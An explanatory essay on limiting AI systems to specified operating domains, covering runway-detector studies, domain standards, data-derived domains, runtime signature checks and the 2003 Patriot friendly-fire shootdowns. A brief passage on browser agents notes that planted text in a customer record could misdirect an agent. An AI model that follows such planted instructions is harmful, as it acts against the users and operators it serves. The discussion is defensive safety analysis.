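# Restricting AI systems to narrowly specified input domains as a safety strategy

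## What it means to restrict an AI system's inputs, and why that might make it safe

Restricting an AI system's inputs means letting it run only in situations that its designers specified in advance. The designers build a test that recognises those situations. When the test doesn't recognise a situation, the system hands over to something simpler or switches off. Driverless underground trains and factory robots inside safety cages already work roughly like this. *Autonomous Systems on a Leash*, an article from the German research institute Fraunhofer, explains that open surroundings produce more unexpected situations, and that narrower conditions make it easier to ensure the system can handle everything that matters.

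AI systems range from those with narrowly specified inputs to those that accept almost anything. The runway detector in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) finds the runway in a picture taken from a landing aircraft, and is meant for approaches to marked runways in clear daylight. A general chatbot accepts any text, including a recipe, a contract, a page of random letters, or a question in a language that none of its developers reads. An engineer can describe the conditions the runway detector will meet and then test whether it handles them. Nobody can write a matching description for the chatbot, so it is unclear what a test of its behaviour would have to cover. The hope behind input restriction is that more AI systems can be made to resemble the runway detector, so that people can verify how they behave.

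### Learned models and untested inputs

Both systems are learned models. A programmer writes the rules of a conventional program, but a learned model gets its behaviour from examples. A training procedure runs the model on many inputs and keeps adjusting its internal numbers until the outputs fit. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and reading the numbers does not reveal it in any usable form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote for governments, describes the inner workings of general-purpose models (those that can handle a wide variety of tasks) as poorly understood. It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risks after release.

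Untested inputs are a risk because many rules can fit the same examples and disagree on other inputs. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) generated landing approaches, rendered them with five sources of imagery, and trained runway detectors that differed only in which sources their training pictures came from. The detector trained only on pictures from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on new X-Plane pictures but poorly on those from the other four sources, even though all the pictures showed good weather and the approaches followed the same geometry. The researchers suspect the detector had learned to rely on how X-Plane draws runways. Detectors trained on ArcGIS and on Bing Maps, which both drape flat satellite images over the ground, did reasonably well on each other's pictures.

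Engineers call the population from which the training examples come the training distribution, and they call an input unlike that population out-of-distribution. The operational design domain, or simply the domain, is the stated set of conditions under which the designers mean the system to work. The two can differ. When Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212 training images against their written domain, only about 64% fell inside it, and they threw out the rest before training. Knowing that an input belongs to either set also doesn't show whether the model will get it right because, as they point out, a model can succeed on out-of-distribution inputs and fail on inputs that look just like its training data.

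The term "operational design domain" comes from J3016, the standard in which the engineering body SAE International defines the levels of driving automation. The 2016 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, made it the preferred term for much of what the 2014 edition called "driving modes". That edition gave the example of a vehicle that drives itself only on one military base, only below 25 miles per hour, or only in daylight. Europe's aviation safety agency has since adapted the definition for machine learning in aircraft, and Fraunhofer extends it to any AI system.

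A domain exit occurs when the actual situation stops meeting the domain's conditions, whether or not this is detected. For example, a landing system restricted to clear weather exits its domain if fog closes in during the approach. Performance need not collapse at that moment. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on runways inside their domain, and it still found 4,632 of the 8,178 test runways in a band just outside it, or about 57%, though that is too few for a crew to rely on when landing.

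### Verification, and how many inputs there are

Verification means showing, by proof, exhaustive test or statistical evidence, that a system meets a stated requirement, which has to be exact before the work can start. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that goals such as "respect people's privacy" allow no formal guarantee until someone turns them into precise specifications. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) contrasts conventional safety-critical systems, which have clear safety specifications, with learned ones, for which engineers have only samples. Engineers often choose machine learning because a specification is hard to write. For example, it is easier to collect ten thousand pictures of runways than to define what a runway looks like in pixels.

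The strategy runs into some difficulty here, since it requires a written specification for a component that people adopted because they could not write one. The solution, if there is one, is to specify the operating conditions rather than the pixels. Dario and colleagues note that engineers can state limits on position, speed or weather even where they cannot say what the image should contain.

Restricting a system's inputs can make it possible to test every one. A controller that reads a three-digit code has 1,000 possible inputs, and at one second per test an engineer can try them all in under 17 minutes. If every answer is right, and the controller always gives the same answer to the same code, verification is complete, even if nobody understands how the controller works inside. If the input is instead a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels, each of the 10,000 pixels can take two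 values, so there are 2 to the power 10,000 possible images, a number with 3,011 digits. If a machine had tested a billion billion images every second since the Big Bang, the number tested so far would have 36 digits. The pictures in *LARD 2.0* measure 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and are in colour. With the usual 256 levels for each of three colours, the number of possible pictures has more than seven million digits.

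Nearly all possible pictures are noise that no camera would produce. Specifying a domain rules these out, but the number left is still large. Six numbers fix the position and attitude of a landing aircraft relative to the runway. Dividing the range of each into 100 steps gives a trillion combinations for a single runway, even without varying the shadows or the wear on the paint. Bougacha and colleagues needed 15 to 40 hours on standard hardware to render the pictures from each source, which numbered at most about 30,000. At the fastest of those rates, rendering a trillion pictures would take more than 50,000 years.

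Restricting the domain of a system that works from images rarely makes exhaustive testing possible. Where a restriction does make it possible, as with the three-digit code, a table of 1,000 correct answers could replace the learned model. The restriction is useful because it specifies the inputs that the other two methods, proof and random testing, are meant to cover. A proof holds under stated conditions, and random tests support conclusions only about the population from which they were drawn. For approaches to marked runways in clear daylight, one can at least argue about what that population is.

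### The argument in five premises

Laid out as an argument, the strategy needs five things to be true:

1. People can specify the domain, that is, write down the conditions under which the system may run.
2. While the system runs, a test can tell whether the present situation belongs to the domain.
3. Engineers can verify that the system meets its safety requirements inside the domain.
4. On a domain exit, the system goes over to a fallback that is itself safe, such as stopping, refusing or handing over to a person.
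5. The restriction stays in force for as long as anyone uses the system.

The conclusion is that the system is safe wherever it operates. Verification covers every situation inside the domain, and when a situation falls outside it, the test detects the exit and the fallback takes over. The written specification defines the domain's boundary, and continued enforcement keeps the result valid after the system has been tested.

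Take any one of these away and the conclusion no longer follows. Suppose the domain for the runway detector reads "good weather" and gives no figure for visibility. The testers will draw the line in one place and the flight crews in another, and the evidence will then concern a different set of landings from the ones that take place. Or suppose the domain is precise but nothing on board measures visibility. Fog drifts in and the detector goes on drawing boxes around what may or may not be a runway. This is a missed exit, and the clear-day test results have no bearing on it. (The opposite error, a false alarm, triggers the fallback when there was no need. It mostly costs usefulness, though breaking off a landing has risks of its own.)

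Even a flawless restriction on inputs doesn't prevent errors inside the domain, because the domain is only the set of conditions in which the designers intended the system to work. A detector designed for clear daylight could still misplace one runway in fifty on a sunny morning.

A safe fallback can't be taken for granted. Stopping is safe for a robot in a cage, but an aircraft in the air can't stop. SAE International treats driving and fallback as distinct functions, and notes that a system may be able to perform one but not the other. A car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams may have to ask its user to take over when it meets a crash scene, which helps only if the user is ready.

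Enforcement can fail even when all the technology works. An airline might switch off a check that keeps interrupting landings, or a manager might extend the detector's use to dusk because it has done so well by day. The existing evidence still holds for the original domain. The dusk landings may all go well too, but that evidence doesn't give the airline a reason to expect them to.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, describe the same dependence for agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks by using tools or machines. Each layer of their design has an assumption and a guarantee, and the guarantee of one layer supplies the assumption of the next. Once the agent acts outside its domain, every later guarantee lapses, however capable the machinery. The guarantees are probabilities, which allows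 a rough calculation. If the five premises fail on a given occasion with probabilities q1 to q5, and nobody knows how the failures are related, then

P(all five hold) ≥ 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3 + q4 + q5).

If each premise is 99% reliable, the whole argument holds at least 95% of the time. At 90% each, that lower bound drops to 50%. These figures are only illustrative, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure the probability that a written domain is complete. But they show that moderate confidence in every premise gives little confidence in the conclusion.

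Safety engineers build arguments of this kind, which they call safety cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents one for an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians. It argues that the learned component meets its requirements in all the defined operating scenarios, that the design monitors erroneous inputs and outputs well enough, and that the response to them is acceptable. The template it follows, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), adds that the argument must address assumptions about the environment that may stop being true in operation. These steps correspond closely to premises 2 to 5. However, that part of the SMIRK argument treats the defined scenarios as context, whereas listing the specification as a separate premise makes it a claim that can turn out to be false.

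### Limits on outputs, permissions and knowledge

Developers also restrict AI systems in several other ways that are easily confused with input limits. An output limit blocks certain results. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, an assistant may send an email only if it contains nothing private to people other than the recipient. A permission limit narrows what the system can reach. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes an agent that copies customer data into Salesforce, a business database. The paper recommends using ordinary code outside the model to restrict the agent's network access to the two sites involved. Developers can also limit a model's knowledge, for instance by leaving material on dangerous pathogens out of its training data.

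None of these makes the model's situation more predictable. The browser agent can visit only two sites, but a customer record on one of them may contain any text, including text that someone planted to misdirect the agent. The permission limit caps the damage. Unlike an input limit, a rule that blocks every address but two works the same way whatever the model does, so engineers can check the rule without understanding the model. An input limit is more ambitious, because it is meant to support a claim about the model's own behaviour.

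Bensalem and colleagues argue that agents need several kinds of limit at once because the relevant facts become available at different times. In their example, a caregiver sends a robot to look in on patients in three rooms. Software can check whether the request is permitted before the robot observes anything, but it needs current sensor data to check whether the surroundings lie within the domain, and it can check the safety of the robot's movements only while the robot is moving. The system blocks the visit to Room 15, even though the request is legitimate, because a clinical procedure is under way there.

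With language models, the word "domain" causes confusion because it can refer to a system's tasks or to its inputs. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) separates domain-specific agents from general-purpose ones by the range of tasks they support. An airline's booking assistant is domain-specific in this sense, but its text box accepts whatever a passenger types. Developers therefore often instruct the model to answer requests on its subject and refuse the rest, an ability that *OffTopicEval* (2025) measures. The restriction then depends on the same model it is meant to restrict.

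## How an operating domain is written down

For a small enough task, people can write the domain down in a line. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that looks for defects in photographs of welds. Experts on the process set limits on the brightness of the photograph and allowed the part to be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and to sit up to 5 millimetres out of place. A road or an airport approach has far more conditions, and people writing a domain for one have to decide which conditions to list before they can set limits on any.

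### Lists of conditions and their limits

Road-vehicle engineers have gone furthest in standardising these lists. The British specification PAS 1883 (2020) and the international standard ISO 34503 (2023) each provide a taxonomy, a hierarchical list of conditions that a domain description may need to cover. ISO 34503 has three main headings. Scenery is everything that stays in place, such as lanes and junctions. The environment covers weather, light and less obvious conditions such as the system's data connection. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) adopts these headings for aircraft.

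Developers then fill in a table, marking each condition as included or excluded and giving its permitted values. They commit to every combination of the included values, so if they include rain on one line and darkness on another, they have also included rainy nights. The system must not run in excluded conditions. Conditions missing from the table are assumed to have no effect on the system, and developers are supposed to validate that assumption later.

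*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes restrictive domains, which admit only what is listed, from permissive ones, which admit everything that isn't excluded. In a restrictive domain, forgetting an entry should only make the system less useful, provided the domain covers that kind of condition. The rule about missing conditions means this protection doesn't extend to kinds of condition that nobody thought of. If the table has a line for rain but none for the angle of the sun, the system may drive into a low sun.

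Starting from a map can help developers omit fewer conditions. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2020), an industry group, advises developers of driverless fleets to define a domain by particular routes rather than by class of road, because engineers apply labels like "arterial" and "collector" inconsistently. It recommends recording the routes' fixed features and local weather, then driving the system over them to find out what it can't handle. Finally, the developer describes the permitted and forbidden conditions in terms the public can understand. AVSC also defines everyday terms numerically. Moderate rain is 0.26 to 0.76 centimetres an hour, fog reduces visibility to less than a kilometre, and an overcast day gives about 1,075 lux of light, a tenth of the figure for full daylight.

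Once a domain has numbers in it, a computer can check some of it for mistakes. Skoglund and colleagues rewrote the ISO 34503 taxonomy as a set of templates in Pkl, a language that Apple developed for configuring software. Each entry has a type and, where it makes sense, a range. Lane width has to lie between 2.7 and 3.2 metres. The direction of travel has no default, so the author must choose left or right. When the researchers entered a speed limit of 31 in a template that capped it at 30, the program rejected the file and pointed to the line responsible. (ASAM, a standards association, has published its own machine-readable format, OpenODD, which reached version 1.0.0 in April 2025.)

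The researchers judged that their Pkl version fully met five of their eight criteria and partly met the other three, including readability. The code doesn't refer back to the taxonomy, so someone has to translate carefully between the two to preserve each parameter's meaning. For instance, the template has a true-or-false field for clear lane markings. A computer can check that the field contains a valid value, but people still have to decide how worn a line can get before it stops being clear, and two developers may well decide differently.

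### The aircraft's domain and the model's domain

Aviation engineers specify domains at more than one level. EASA, the European aviation safety agency, uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole system works and "operational design domain" for those of the part that contains the learned model. Car engineers use "operational design domain" for the whole vehicle, so the term can mean different things in documents from the two industries.

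*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, by Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, shows how engineers derive a model's domain from the domain of the component that contains it. Its example is a flight envelope, the set of altitudes and speeds at which an aircraft may fly. Suppose the designers assign the take-off part of the envelope to a learned component, and specify speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. They have too little data on take-offs from below sea level to train a model, so they give the model a smaller domain that starts at sea level. The software around the model then has to handle the altitudes below that.

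Requirements can get lost when designers turn a description of the operating domain into numeric ranges. For example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the speed range stops at Mach 0.4, a reader can't tell whether the designers meant to exclude cargo aircraft or missed a requirement. If they missed one, they will discover it when a cargo aircraft exceeds the limit in operation.

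The model's domain may also be larger than the aircraft's. Werner and colleagues note that training a model on a wider domain than the system needs can improve its performance, and Kaakai and colleagues mention robustness as a reason for doing so. A moment of flight can therefore be inside the model's domain but outside the aircraft's.

For a learned model, listing the range of each value is not enough. Werner and colleagues add two columns to the ISO table, one for the sensor that supplies each value and one for how often the different values occur. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows why frequency matters, using a model that distinguishes cats from dogs. If the model recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, a tester who shows it 900 cats and 100 dogs will report an accuracy of 94%, while a tester who shows it 100 cats and 900 dogs will report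 86%. Both have tested inside the same written domain. At Germany's ratio of about three dogs to four cats, the correct figure is 90.7%.

Wiesbrock's solution is to attach probabilities to the written conditions, which can depend on one another. On a railway line, for example, the chance of snow depends on the temperature, and the temperature depends on the season. The people writing the domain only have to supply the overall frequency of each condition and a formula for how one depends on another, and an algorithm works out the remaining probabilities. For a new kind of service, those frequencies may be partly guesswork.

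### The runway detector's domain in full

*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) sets out most of the domain that Dario and colleagues later used for their runway detector. It begins with the geometry of a landing, which it describes with six numbers. Three give the aircraft's position relative to the aiming point, a spot 300 metres past the start of the runway, and the other three give its attitude.

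| Parameter | What it measures | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| Along-track distance | Distance to the aiming point, measured along the runway's centreline | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | Slope of the line down to the aiming point | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | Angle to the left or right of the centreline | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw | Direction of the nose relative to the runway | −10° to 10° |
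| Pitch | Tilt of the nose relative to the horizontal | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | Tilt of the wings relative to the horizontal | −10° to 10° |

The position ranges describe a cone that opens out from the runway. At three nautical miles, the aircraft may be about 213 to 369 metres above the aiming point and up to about 389 metres to either side of the centreline. At the near end, 148 metres away, it must be 6 to 10 metres up and within about 10 metres of the centreline.

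The remaining conditions are based more on what a detector can do. An object detector can find runways in an image, but it can't tell which of two parallel runways the aircraft should land on. Cappi and colleagues therefore limited the domain to landings in which the aircraft is inside the cone of only one runway. They also required the runway to be fully visible and to have the standard pattern of stripes near its threshold, known as the piano. Dario and colleagues added a requirement for daylight with no fog, rain or other bad weather.

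The single-runway rule excludes some approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. By the ranges in the table, an aircraft three nautical miles out and perfectly lined up with one runway is also inside the cone of any parallel runway less than about 389 metres away, provided the two aiming points are level with each other. Some large airports have parallel runways closer together than that. Cappi and colleagues say that engineers who introduce such a restriction must negotiate it with the designers of the whole system, which seems right because it changes where the system can be used.

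The domain so far describes aircraft and runways, but the detector receives pixels. A direct translation would define the detector's domain as the infinite set of pictures a camera might take on such landings, a description that Cappi and colleagues call "unexploitable". They instead use the aircraft's position and attitude and the camera's focal length to work out where the runway can appear in the picture. They express weather as ranges of brightness and contrast wide enough to cover all the weather the system must handle. Engineers have to justify each of these translations. Dario and colleagues' version gives no figure for the daylight condition, although AVSC's table of light levels suggests that one would be possible.

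Even the conditions with figures proved hard to keep to. Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 training pictures and found that 7,868, or 64%, fell within the written domain's six ranges. The share that meets every condition may be lower, because the pictures carry no information about weather or lighting. Awkward flying can't explain the mismatch, because the pictures are synthetic and whoever generated them could have put the camera anywhere. Cappi and colleagues, who set out the ranges, had also developed the collection of pictures. Dario and colleagues take the result as an illustration of how difficult it is to work with one definition of a domain. But they could identify the 4,344 pictures outside the ranges only because somebody had written the ranges down.

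The 7,868 pictures that were kept show 27 runways, 22 of which were used for training, but the written domain includes any runway with the right markings.

### Deriving a domain from recorded data

Another weakness of ranges is that they permit every combination of the values within them, while real operating conditions rarely include every combination. The right landing speed depends on the weather, for example, so some permitted speeds are not acceptable in some permitted weather. Experts may find it almost impossible to write down all such dependencies in advance. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, try to derive the domain from recordings instead.

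Their method treats each recorded state of the system as a point and places a bell-shaped function, called a kernel, on top of it. With a single parameter, the kernel at the recorded value xᵢ gives any other value x an affinity of

aᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2sᵢ²).

This is 1 at the recording itself and falls towards 0 further away. The width sᵢ depends on the distance to the nearest other recording. Kernels are wide where the recordings lie close together and narrow around an isolated one, which therefore has little influence. The method then combines the affinities from all N recordings:

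a(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁(x)) × (1 − a₂(x)) × … × (1 − a_N(x)).

If two recordings give a state affinities of 0.6 and 0.5, and the others contribute almost nothing, the combined affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A state belongs to the domain if its combined affinity reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, developers hold back some recordings and choose what share of similar future states, say 10%, they are willing to exclude by mistake. They can also supply examples of states that must stay outside the domain. The method then keeps shrinking the kernels responsible until all of those examples have a low affinity.

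Christensen and colleagues tested this on a collision-avoidance system for aircraft whose domain was already known, so they could check the method's result against it. They used 622,110 observed states for the part of the system that handles vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for the horizontal part, and tested the result on a million new states for each. More than 99% of the states that the method placed inside the domain belonged there. Accepting every state would have been right 79% of the time for the vertical part and 74% for the horizontal. But with the threshold set for 10% mistaken exclusions, the method recognised only 59% of the vertical states that belonged to the known domain and 46% of the horizontal ones, because the observed states didn't cover large parts of the domain. The 10% applies only to new states that resemble the recorded ones, so it doesn't conflict with these figures.

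These errors are safer because they cause false alarms rather than missed exits. The method also worked well when the researchers cut a hole in the middle of the domain, removing the states in which two aircraft were within 300 feet vertically and eight seconds or less from their closest approach. A simpler technique, which wraps the data in the tightest shape without dents, wrongly admitted 55% of test states from the hole. The kernels admitted 4.2%, and about 0.5% after the researchers supplied states from the hole as examples to exclude.

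The results were weaker in an artificial case with five parameters and only 1,000 recordings. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the method admitted 86% of the states it should have excluded. Setting the threshold from held-back recordings largely fixed this, and the method excluded at least 93% of outside states in a set of tests that included the five-parameter domain. The first result still suggests that sparse data is a problem when there are many parameters, and most interesting domains have many more than five.

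Christensen and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation: the derived domain reflects where the data are dense and has no direct connection to safety. If pilots often enter a dangerous state, the domain will include it. People also still choose which parameters to record, and even a million recordings of altitude and speed can't reveal that a model is sensitive to something nobody measured.

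### Human categories and what affects the model

The main objection to written domains is that the conditions people write down need not be the ones that matter to the model. Ryan and McDermid make this argument in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* Engineers use learned models where they lack a full specification, so they may also be unable to specify the domain correctly. They describe roads, weather and other road users, while the model receives arrays of numbers. Refining the description or collecting more data may "plug a few more holes", as the paper puts it, but the mismatch remains, and the effort may produce false confidence.

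Ryan and McDermid illustrate the point with a piece of street art that a popular object detector labelled as a bus. They also cite the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. Neither case quite proves the argument, because a more thorough domain description could have listed both street art and people pushing bicycles.

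The runway detector offers better evidence. Its written domain rules out fog but doesn't mention camera noise. The detector got about 20% of ordinary test pictures wrong. When Dario and colleagues added simulated fog, its errors rose to 29% at the heaviest of three settings. Random noise raised them to 32% at the lightest setting and 82% at the heaviest. The settings for fog and noise don't share a common scale, and real fog may be worse than the simulated kind. Still, fog is what a person would think of first, and it caused fewer errors than noise, which the written domain omits. The detector that did well only on pictures from X-Plane is a similar case, since a taxonomy of scenery and weather has no entry for the software that generated the picture.

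The car industry group AVSC warns that an automated vehicle won't perceive many of the listed variables the way people do. A car whose domain permits moderate rain doesn't necessarily measure rainfall. "Moderate rain" is a proxy for how much the rain obstructs the sensors and how that obstruction combines with other factors. In aviation, Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for data that lie inside the domain as written but would have been outside it if the domain had included at least one more parameter.

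Ryan and McDermid propose examining the trained model, finding out where it actually works, and correcting the written domain to match. They admit they don't know how feasible this is. Someone would have to translate the model's internal workings into terms a safety engineer can use, and might have to do so again after each round of training.

Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, accept that it may be impossible to completely define the operating context of a system in an open environment. They also find that published definitions of the operational design domain are inconsistent. One covers the conditions a system is designed for, and another covers everything it can be exposed to on the road. They advise starting with a sparse description and adding detail only when a safety analysis shows it is needed. A first draft for a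 delivery robot might list "moisture" without further detail. Whether it needs to specify rainfall, wet floors or a fogged lens depends on the tyres and the camera, which the designers may not have chosen yet.

This keeps the list to a sensible length. The analysis also covers each design decision, so choosing a camera might well prompt someone to ask about noise. But it doesn't fully answer Ryan and McDermid, because the people doing the safety analysis think in human categories too.

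A stronger reply is that a written domain can be useful without matching the model's categories, because it specifies which situations the evidence covers. If engineers draw their test cases at random from real operation inside the domain, those cases will contain murals, noise and other unlisted features about as often as they occur in operation. If the model handles any of these badly, it will make errors in the tests, and the engineers don't need to know why. How many tests this takes is a separate problem. The reply is weaker when the test pictures are synthetic, because features that nobody thought of may never get into them. It also fails if an unlisted condition changes after the tests, for instance when an airline fits a new camera.

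People can write down a domain precisely enough to test against, but they cannot show that they have listed everything that matters. This matters less when the operator controls the unlisted conditions. A factory that inspects welds owns the camera, the lamps and the parts, so it can keep them as they were during testing, including features nobody wrote down. An airline can keep its cameras unchanged, but not the runways.

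## Signatures that can be checked, and the error record of weapons that rely on them

A written domain restricts an AI system only if something checks, while the system runs, whether the current situation belongs to the domain. The check uses a signature, a measurable feature or set of features that marks a situation or object as part of the domain. A signature is checkable if a simple test that doesn't depend on the AI model can confirm it during operation.

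Weapons have the longest record of any machines that act on signatures. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) names four that armed forces have had for decades: Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles; Aegis, a combat system for warships; Patriot, which fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles; and Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects a radar and then dives on it. Each can select and attack a target by itself under defined conditions. The domain here is a class of target, and the signature is whatever the sensors use to recognise that class. These older weapons mostly follow rules that engineers wrote, so their failures are evidence about signatures themselves, separate from the problem that learned models are opaque.

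### Five criteria for a signature

How far anyone can rely on a signature depends on five things:

1. It is measurable, meaning that an instrument can read it while the system runs.
2. It is sharply bounded, so that every reading falls clearly inside or outside.
3. The reading comes through a channel independent of the model, so that one mistake can't spoil both the model's answer and the check on it.
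4. It is hard to imitate, whether by accident or on purpose.
5. It is tied to what actually matters, so that it changes when the danger does.

A signature can be measurable, sharp and independent of the model but still useless if the wrong objects also have it or if it has little to do with the danger. Four examples show how rarely a signature meets all the criteria.

| Criterion | Geofence | Transponder code | Radar emission | "A combatant" |
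|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sharply bounded | Yes | A reply is right or wrong, but silence is ambiguous | Mostly, given a library of known radars | No |
| Independent of the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, because a person or a model has to judge |
| Hard to imitate | Fairly | Yes, with encryption | No, because decoys can copy it | No |
| Tied to what matters | Only to the place | To friends, not to enemies | To the radar, not to its owner | Mostly |

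A geofence is a boundary on a digital map, which the system compares with its own position. This check works well unless transmitters on the ground fake the satellite navigation signals, but the system can't determine from its position alone what is there today.

Military aircraft carry an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) transponder, which answers coded radio queries. A correct reply to an encrypted query is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a missile, a foreign airliner and a friendly jet with an electrical fault all fail to answer.

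A receiver can identify a radar's type from the frequency and rhythm of its emission, but not who is operating it. According to *Machine Failing*, an article on software in military accidents, a US Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16 in March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, and the pilot responded by destroying the battery with a missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reports that the battery was mistaken for an enemy one.

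"Combatant" comes closest to what the laws of war care about, although they also protect fighters who surrender. No instrument reads it. A model could classify people from pictures, but the check would then be another model's opinion. A rifle is easier to detect, but farmers carry rifles too, and some fighters hide theirs. (Some proposals for international rules would limit autonomous weapons to certain types of target, partly for this reason.)

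### The Tornado and the anti-radiation missile

The mission of Patriot units in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board counts up to 40 American units and 22 from other coalition countries. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was at about 17,900 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

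The Patriot computer classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the features it used. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were "very broad" because engineers had based them on the many types available worldwide, and a jet coming in to land met them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. A signature can be precisely defined and still match the wrong objects if its ranges are too wide.

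IFF should have prevented this. The battery had a working interrogator for Mode 4, which is encrypted, but got no answer. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that some power failures produced no cockpit warning. Ground crew had found Mode 4 working before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery hadn't loaded the Mode 1 codes, possibly because it lacked a proper link to its headquarters.

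The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot control stations display the computer's conclusions as icons, so an operator who wanted to disagree had to work back to the evidence. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited.

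US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, found no negligence. Its investigators decided that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This reflects worse on the signature than a finding of negligence would have, because it means a crew could destroy a friendly aircraft by following the rules.

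*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) analyzes the accident with a method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. The method assumes that accidents often come from interactions between parts rather than from a broken part, and that they most often happen when a controller's picture of a process doesn't match the process. The mismatch was large in 2003. Patriot's automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but the Defense Science Board counted only nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, compared with some 41,000 coalition sorties. According to an Army briefing quoted in *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003), some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied because training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years.

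With those numbers, if one friendly flight in a hundred had a faulty transponder, there would be 410 silent friendly flights and nine silent missiles, so about 98% of silent objects would be friendly. The 1% is invented for illustration, but the Defense Science Board judged that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises.

In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, the physicist Theodore Postol concluded that there was never a reason to fire at an aeroplane, because the Iraqi air force was grounded. He is right, but the Patriot crew didn't know their target was an aeroplane.

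### The F/A-18 and the missile that wasn't there

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the Patriot launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before anything fired. This arrangement failed within days, according to *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from near Karbala in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports CENTCOM's account of what followed. One Patriot battery identified a jet as an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which marked its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also identified the jet as a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The matching reports made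 everyone "increasingly confident". Patriot missiles then destroyed the F/A-18 and killed its pilot. CENTCOM's summary did not explain how the batteries mistook a plane for a much faster missile.

Hawley's explanation is that electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and that the interceptor's own seeker, finding no ballistic missile, picked up the F/A-18 instead. *Machine Failing* adds that Patriot radars working close together could create such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft.

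If so, the second battery's report added very little evidence. If two radars each give a false track once in a thousand times, both will do so once in a million times when their errors are independent, but may do so nearly once in a thousand times when they share a cause of error. Here, the presence of a second radar may itself have caused the false tracks. The independence criterion therefore has to cover independence between sensors as well as independence from an AI model, because two readings of the same kind, from the same kind of instrument, can be wrong together.

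The accounts disagree about who decided to fire. According to CENTCOM's summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley writes that the officer in charge only ordered the launchers to "ready", and either didn't know or didn't remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which the first available launcher would fire. According to a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, an operator approved the computer's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". None of the three accounts describes a check against evidence from outside the Patriot network.

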